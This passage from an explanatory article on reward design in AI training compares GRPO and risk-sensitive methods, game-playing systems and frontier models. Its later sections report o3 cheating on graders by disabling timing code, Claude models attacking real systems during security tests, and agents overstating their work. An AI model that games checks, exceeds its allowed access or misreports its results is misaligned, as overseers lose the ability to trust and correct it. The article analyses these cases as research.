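| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Risk-Sensitive GRPO | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

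Both methods helped when the model had many attempts. Best-of-eight training slightly reduced single-attempt success in mathematics and coding, but greatly increased it on puzzles from an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, where ordinary training had stalled. The model solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once during best-of-eight training, compared with 12% during ordinary training.

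In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more hard problems after risk-seeking training than after GRPO, but was slightly less reliable on easy ones. It never solved 8% of problems after GRPO but sometimes solved them after risk-seeking training, and the reverse was true for 3%. Another 3% were always solved after GRPO but only usually solved after risk-seeking training, and the reverse was true for 1%.

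A model can still solve fewer problems after risk-seeking training than before it, though the drop may be smaller than with GRPO. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama3.1-8B found a right answer within 32 attempts 89.6% of the time before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after Risk-Sensitive GRPO.

The two research groups got different results from changing the objective during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained for the best of eight attempts during the first 1,500 steps and for single attempts afterwards. Compared with a model trained only for single attempts, the resulting model did better when given several attempts and no worse when given one. Jiang and colleagues tried lowering β over time, but none of their schedules beat a constant β of 2 on single attempts.

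They also got poor results from Walder and Karkhanis's method, which succeeded on 16.7% of single attempts, compared with 21.4% for GRPO. They attribute this to its lack of negative advantages, which means wrong attempts are not penalised. Other best-of-k methods did better in the same comparison. One reached 51.0% success within 32 attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 48.3% for Risk-Sensitive GRPO, but its success rate on single attempts was lower.

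### When a group of attempts becomes a tournament

Best-of-k training resembles a contest with one large prize, because only the top result counts and a wider spread makes a very good result more likely. But the attempts in a best-of-k group all contribute to one score instead of competing with each other. That score depends on how good the best attempt is, whereas a contest's prize is the same for any winning margin. Hvide's prediction of high risk and low effort doesn't apply here because it relies on rivals who each reduce their effort when the result depends more on luck.

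Dividing by the standard deviation makes ordinary GRPO depend much more on which attempts score higher and less on the size of the gap, especially in small groups. Subtracting the group's average doesn't have this effect. With two attempts, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the margin. Suppose a careful method always scores 0.9, and a shortcut scores 1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. The shortcut averages −0.1, but it beats the careful method in 90% of comparisons, so training favours it.

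Some rewards are designed to make attempts compete. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) scores long answers by comparing them with other attempts at the same question. Developers can't use this training reward to measure progress, because the quality of the competing attempts changes as the model learns.

A bonus for being different unintentionally makes attempts compete, and Gao and colleagues calculate how much this weakens the bonus under GRPO. With two attempts, both receive the same bonus, so subtracting the average removes it. With four attempts, GRPO keeps only a third of the bonus's intended effect, and with eight, three-sevenths. If a developer instead gives every attempt the group's best score, subtracting the average leaves every attempt with zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

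To test this, they trained a model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, and rewarded it for reproducing the real spread of opinion. With two attempts per question, GRPO instead made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each attempt with its effect on the whole group's reward, and lowered the error to 0.08.

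### Training agents to avoid rare disasters

*TAP* (tail-aware post-training; Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses entropic risk with a negative β to train agents whose shortcuts usually work but occasionally cause serious harm.

In the first experiment, an agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always earns 0.6. The risky one earns 1.3 nine times in ten and −1.5 otherwise, an average of 1.02. The agent trained with GRPO learned to take the risky action, and the one trained with TAP learned to take the safe one. When the researchers lowered the risky action's usual reward to 0.3, so that it never beat the safe action, both agents learned to take the safe action.

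Whether TAP's caution is an improvement depends on what the user wants. In another test, based on US financial returns since 1927, the agent trained with TAP chose one-month government bills, which earned 3.3% a year on average. The agent trained with GRPO chose shares, which earned 12.2% and which many long-term investors would prefer.

For agents with tools, the safe option is often to check before acting. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of causing harm that lowers the reward by 1.5, which is an average loss of 0.15. A risk-neutral agent should check first if checking lowers the reward by no more than 0.15. A risk-averse agent with β = −2 should check even if doing so lowers the reward by up to 0.53.

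Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 simulated office and technical jobs, to test such choices. In one job, a user asks the agent to delete three old database tables. In 10% of episodes, another program still uses the tables, and they contain 1,126 prices stored nowhere else. The agent can use a tool to find this out, but doing so lowers its reward. The researchers also adapted CAPE-Bench, in which a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, determines whether an action breaks the rules.

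The table shows how often agents caused harm in *risky episodes*, those in which acting directly was dangerous.

| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE-Bench | Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench | OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |
| CAPE-Bench | Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 25.4% |
| SafeTask | Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask | OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
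| SafeTask | Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

GRPO made every agent more harmful, much as training on the final reward led the clinical agents to ask fewer questions. This was expected, because Dong and colleagues had set the rewards so that acting directly earned more on average than checking. TAP made every agent less harmful than before training, but on SafeTask all three still caused harm in more than half of the risky episodes.

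The TAP agents became safer while still completing most safe tasks. In safe episodes on SafeTask, they completed 94% to 99% of tasks, compared with about 99% for GRPO. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B trained with TAP asked for permission in almost every episode and completed 94.9% of safe tasks, up from 85.9% with GRPO. OLMo-3-7B completed 74.6% with TAP, ten points fewer than with GRPO. When Qwen3-8B acted as a shop assistant in a separate test, the rate of harm fell from 51.2% to 3.1% with TAP and rose to 55.2% with GRPO.

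The 0.0% result has limited generality because it comes from 32 pairs of test tasks based on four templates. The researchers chose these templates partly because the untrained model already took the careful route at least occasionally. Most results also come from a single training run. On SafeTask, telling the untrained OLMo-3-7B to be careful reduced harm to 80.0%, slightly below TAP's 81.6%.

### How TAP changes the credit for checking

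TAP first standardises each group's scores as GRPO does, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then weights each attempt by exp(βz), where z is its standardised score and β is −2. Because β is negative, lower-scoring attempts get more weight, so if one attempt in a group of 32 is a disaster, it gets the largest weight.

| Attempt | Number | Score | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
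|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks first | 8 | 0.9 | −0.04 | +1.00 |
| Acts directly, no harm | 23 | 1 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Acts directly, causes harm | 1 | −1 | −5.52 | −30.99 |

The advantages of the attempts that acted directly add up to +0.29 under GRPO and about −8 under TAP, so GRPO makes acting directly slightly more likely, while TAP makes checking more likely.

This reversal requires at least three different scores. If every attempt were either right or wrong, TAP would multiply all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same number, changing how much the group counted but not which attempts TAP favoured.

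Standardising the scores keeps TAP cautious throughout training. As a model's attempts become more alike, their raw scores vary less, and a fixed β has less effect. Without standardising, harm on SafeTask was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B, 90.8% for OLMo-3-7B and 99.6% for Gemma-3-4B.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take a related approach based on the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. They train one model and let users choose how cautious it should be, so developers don't have to fix the level of caution during training.

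### Why a larger penalty may not help

As an alternative to TAP, keeping GRPO and penalising harm more heavily reduced harm only slightly. When Dong and colleagues multiplied SafeTask's negative rewards by 8, harm fell from 99.7% to 94.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 99.3% to 94.8% for OLMo-3-7B and from 99.0% to 95.9% for Gemma-3-4B.

Standardisation cancels most of the change, just as it cancelled the size of the web agent's bonus for submitting a form. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight fails and scores d points less than the other seven, which all score the same. The group's average is d/8 below the score of the seven, so the failure is 7d/8 below average and each of the others is d/8 above it. The standard deviation is

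√([(7d/8)² + 7 × (d/8)²] / 8) = d√7/8

Dividing by this standard deviation gives the failure an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, and each of the others +0.38. The penalty d cancels, so the advantages are the same whether d is 1 point or 1,000. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general formula for right-or-wrong scores. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)) and each success gets √((1 − p)/p).

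Groups without a failure make the problem worse. Suppose two attempts in every group of eight check first and score 0.9. The other six act directly, and each scores 1 with 90% probability and otherwise fails. The last two columns show the total advantage of those six attempts, averaged over all possible groups. A positive number means that training favours acting directly.

| Score for a failure | Average score for acting directly | With standardisation | Without it |
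|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | +1.5 | −0.15 |
| −8 | 0.1 | +1.5 | −1.2 |
| −100 | −9.1 | +1.4 | −15 |

Checking has the higher average score in every row, but standardised GRPO favours acting directly even when a failure scores −100. In the 53% of groups where nothing goes wrong, standardisation magnifies the small loss from checking, as in the prescription example.

The penalty matters more in larger groups, which are more likely to contain a failure. With the same proportions in groups of 32, only 8% of groups would have no failure, and a large enough penalty would make GRPO favour checking. TAP also needs failures to learn from. In the example with groups of eight, TAP would favour acting directly, because checking has the worst score in any group without a failure.

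Dong and colleagues conclude that the objective has to change, not the size of the penalty. But their ablations don't include a larger penalty without standardisation, which would be enough to favour checking in this example. The experiments therefore show that TAP works better than standardised GRPO, but not that a risk-neutral method must fail.

### When reward weights still matter

When every attempt in a group fails, the weight of a step reward cancels under standardised GRPO, as it did for the data-analysis agents. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar result from training, where weights across a tenfold range produced advantages of similar size and final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%.

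Weights matter when attempts differ in more than one way. Suppose one attempt gets the right answer with a step score of 0.2, and another gets a wrong answer with a step score of 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 point, the first attempt ranks higher when the step score has a weight of 1 (1.2 against 0.8) but lower when the weight is 2 (1.4 against 1.6). Standardisation doesn't undo this change in order.

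Developers can also standardise each kind of reward separately before weighting and adding them, as the GRPO variant GDPO does. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes this calculation, which applies the chosen weights to rewards on a common scale. But if only one kind of reward varies and the developer standardises the total again, that reward's weight cancels as before.

Not dividing scores by their standard deviation preserves the size of the differences between them as well as their order. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that standardisation treats scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 much like scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test on open-ended writing and instructions, training without the division improved faster. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that leaving out the division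 helped when scores were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong scores.

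## What large game-playing systems and frontier models show

Most of the training experiments so far used models small enough to train several times under different rewards. The largest systems usually get only one full training run, so much of the evidence about them comes from watching what they do. Game-playing systems are the easiest to interpret because their developers published the rewards.

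### AlphaGo and the size of a win

In the board game Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on wins and losses, with no reward for the margin.

Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, often saw the winning side give away points near the end. A lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points might shrink to 0.5, but these moves never lost the game. The usual explanation is that AlphaGo gave up points for safety. If one move leads to a 10-point win 97% of the time and another to a half-point win 99% of the time, an agent rewarded only for winning should choose the second. But some of the moves don't seem to have made the win any safer. In those positions, every sensible move wins and earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a larger win.

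AlphaGo's play when losing drew attention during its fourth game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Lee played a surprising 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led the team, said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70% at that point and plunged at move 87. Observers thought some of its later moves were very poor. 9to5Google reported the researcher Mile Gu's explanation that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, a program that maximises this chance picks moves that succeed unless the opponent finds the exact reply. This resembles bold play at unfavourable odds.

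The reward can't explain the mistake at move 79, because an agent with a 70% chance of winning has no need to gamble. Redmond was convinced that Lee's move didn't work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*), so AlphaGo probably misjudged the position. Misjudgement may also have contributed to the later moves. A trap is a good gamble only if the opponent might fall into it, and a program that overestimates this chance will set traps that a professional easily avoids.

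### What KataGo's score term changed

KataGo, an open-source Go program, also gives some weight to the margin. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, the program adds a score term to the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the program predicts at the start of its search, and b is the width of the board, normally 19. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards. The score term always lies between −c and c, so any win still earns more than any loss. The term also grows more slowly as the margin rises further above the prediction. With c = 0.5, beating the prediction by 10 points adds 0.15, and beating it by 100 points adds only 0.44, which discourages the program from chasing unlikely large gains.

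Suppose the program can choose between a solid move that loses by exactly 5 points and a gamble that either wins by 1 or loses by 20. The table shows, for each reward, the chance of winning at which the gamble and the solid move are equally good.

| Reward | Gamble if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0% |
| Win or loss plus score term, c = 0.4 | 8% |
| Win or loss plus score term, c = 0.5 | 9% |
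| Margin only | 71% |

Even a modest weight on the score therefore rules out the most desperate gambles and rewards the program for keeping its points when it is sure to win. However, the program will also accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a better margin. With c = 0.4, one point near the predicted score is worth about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. None of Wu's published comparisons removes it alone, so they don't show how much it changed the program's strength or style. One run instead removed the training targets for predicting the final score and who will own each part of the board, and it took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

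Those predictions give more detailed feedback without necessarily changing the goal. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, it can learn which corner that was. But KataGo's search calculates the score term from the score predictions, so this run may have lost that term too.

### Hand-weighted rewards in Dota 2

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each player takes roughly 20,000 actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019. Its developers used their knowledge of the game to choose the rewards at the start of the project.

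| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 |
| Own character dies | −1 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |

Destroying a barracks initially earns more reward than winning the game, but every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes played. After 40 minutes, a barracks earns 0.78 and a win still earns 5. Without this adjustment, training would have concentrated on the late game, when players are more powerful and collect far more reward. The developers also corrected for overlapping rewards by setting a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy character, because the gold and experience from the kill already earn so much.

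OpenAI published two comparisons between agents trained on detailed rewards and agents rewarded only for winning or losing. In a one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI (2018) found that the agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best agent trained on detailed rewards.

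The other comparison used the full five-player game. On its scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the champions 254. An agent trained only on wins and losses reached 155 but learned much more slowly than one with the detailed rewards. Berner and colleagues watched its games and thought it played less effectively early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. We would expect this if the agent could connect late actions with the result more easily than early ones.

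However, the five-player comparison changed the discounting as well as the rewards. The agent with detailed rewards had a time horizon of 180 seconds, at which a reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its value. The researchers raised the other agent's horizon to an hour, at which the same reward counts for about 85%. With the shorter horizon, the final result would hardly have affected early play. The experiment shows that a final reward can be enough to learn a long game, but not how much of the delay came from removing the other rewards.

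OpenAI trained its one-against-one agent with a special reward for "creep blocking", a useful technique of standing in front of friendly troops to slow them down. An employee later left a two-against-two agent training during a holiday, and it learned the technique without that reward. OpenAI also discovered a bug that had been giving agents a large penalty for reaching level 25, yet the affected version still beat amateur teams. Good play is therefore weak evidence that an agent's rewards are what its designers intended.

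### AlphaStar and human examples

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, another long strategy game, and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. They used human games to guide exploration instead of rewarding gold or towers.

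AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty for moving away from that imitation policy, and sometimes an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. The researchers tested these forms of guidance in a smaller version of the training setup. In the ratings below, a program that never acts has a rating of 0.

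| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1020 |
| With a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies as well | 1540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent, which is rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground troops does worse when it first tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. Imitating human games gave AlphaStar a starting point where it could learn from the final reward, as pretraining does for a language model.

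The last two rows also show that AlphaStar didn't rely on the final result alone, because both the penalty and the strategy rewards affected what it learned. The researchers didn't test hand-weighted rewards like those of OpenAI Five, and the two projects used different games, training methods and amounts of computing, so we can't tell from their results which kind of guidance works better.

Changing AlphaStar's training opponents made it more reliable, even though the reward for winning stayed the same. An agent trained only against current versions of itself reached a rating of 1519, but its lowest win rate against any past version was 46%. When half its training games were against past versions, with harder opponents chosen more often, its rating was 1540 and its lowest win rate rose to 71%. Like risk-averse training, this method pushes an agent to improve its weakest results.

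According to the forum post *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a later version of AlphaStar beat a former world champion in four games out of five but had not mastered scouting, or finding out what the opponent is doing. Scouting earns no direct reward, so the agent may have had trouble learning its value. It may also have faced too few opponents who punished poor scouting. Nobody has published a test that separates these explanations.

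### Language models that game their scores

Developers of frontier language models publish much less about the rewards they use in training. Outside evaluators can see a model's behaviour but usually have to guess how training produced it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models cheated on programming tasks. When asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 instead retrieved the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and disabled part of the timing. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of o3's attempts on one large set of tasks, and over 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the whole scoring program. The second set was also harder and used different supporting software, so being able to read the scoring program may not explain the whole difference.

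Clearer instructions made little difference. A review by the research nonprofit MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), repeats METR's figures for one task. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts, and in 95% when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 attempts per version, this difference could be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. o3 was also asked ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intentions and answered "no" every time, so it probably didn't misunderstand them in that case.

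METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in these tests, and infers that they learned to cheat on similar tasks in training. If so, a faulty grader is a simpler explanation than a poor balance between final and per-step rewards. A fake solution that gets full marks earns the same final reward as a real one, however large that reward is. A penalty for each step could further encourage cheating, since cheating often takes less work, but METR had no information about whether o3's training included one.

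### Recklessness in security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The company found that the models repeatedly continued the task when this could cause harm and explained away evidence that the systems were real.

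Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had put more weight on the faulty setup and the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. The later assessment tested that belief by editing the record of an incident and running the model again. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue the attack when the edited record suggested that nobody had authorised it.

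The misleading instructions and faulty setup therefore explain how the incidents became possible, but they don't fully explain the models' conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single cause. Some training tasks were impossible because of design faults, and models sometimes tried to complete them by making up data or guessing passwords. But mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes early in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning to 2.0% near the end. If the rewards had consistently encouraged this reasoning, we would expect it to have become more common.

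The best evidence that rewards matter comes from tasks that Anthropic deliberately made impossible. A model earned reward on these tasks only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This raises the reward for stopping, much as credit for abstaining raises the reward for not guessing. Anthropic trained one copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 with more tasks of this general kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the partly trained version that both started from.

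That comparison changed both the tasks the model practised and the rewards it earned on them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weight on finishing. An earlier decision by Anthropic is even harder to interpret. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without the early alignment tasks. The released version had also received a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. In the clinical simulations, agents that lost points for each question learned to ask too few, but Anthropic hasn't shown that its penalty had a similar effect. At the time, the two versions' alignment scores differed by no more than the usual variation between runs.

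### Agents that overstate their work

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes a different problem in agents at AI companies. On tasks where it is hard to measure progress and improve step by step, agents did easier versions of the work and overstated what they had achieved.

A grader could produce this behaviour by judging only how complete the finished work looks. If an agent scores lower for admitting that part of a task is unfinished than for not mentioning it, training will favour not mentioning it. Training might also concentrate on results that a program can check, which would give agents little practice at other work. Or such tasks may be harder.

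Comparing successive released models doesn't identify the cause of such behaviour either. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's alignment improvements ranged from pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so we can't trace the difference to rewards alone.

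### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would improve the behaviour.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Too much weight on finishing the task | Train copies of one model, changing only the ratio of final to per-step rewards |
| A grader that accepts bad work | Keep the weights and repair the grader |
| Training tasks with no honest solution | Keep the weights and repair or remove those tasks |
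| Misleading instructions | Keep the trained model and correct the instructions |

The first three comparisons require several training runs per setting, because two runs with identical rewards can produce different behavior. Usually only the developer can afford these runs, though smaller copies of a model would provide some evidence. Outsiders can make the last comparison, as METR did with o3.

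A developer could also use existing records to compare the rewards for attempts at the same task. If attempts in which the model overstated its results scored higher than those in which it reported them honestly, the reward encouraged overstatement. To show whether the weights were responsible, the developer would have to publish each part of the reward separately, including any rescaling, because methods such as GRPO can cancel the effect of a seemingly important weight.

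Several OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. According to MIRI's review, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning such creatures than to similar answers that didn't. OpenAI had then trained later models on some of the resulting text. The fault was in what the reward model scored highly, so changing the balance between final and per-step rewards would not have corrected it.
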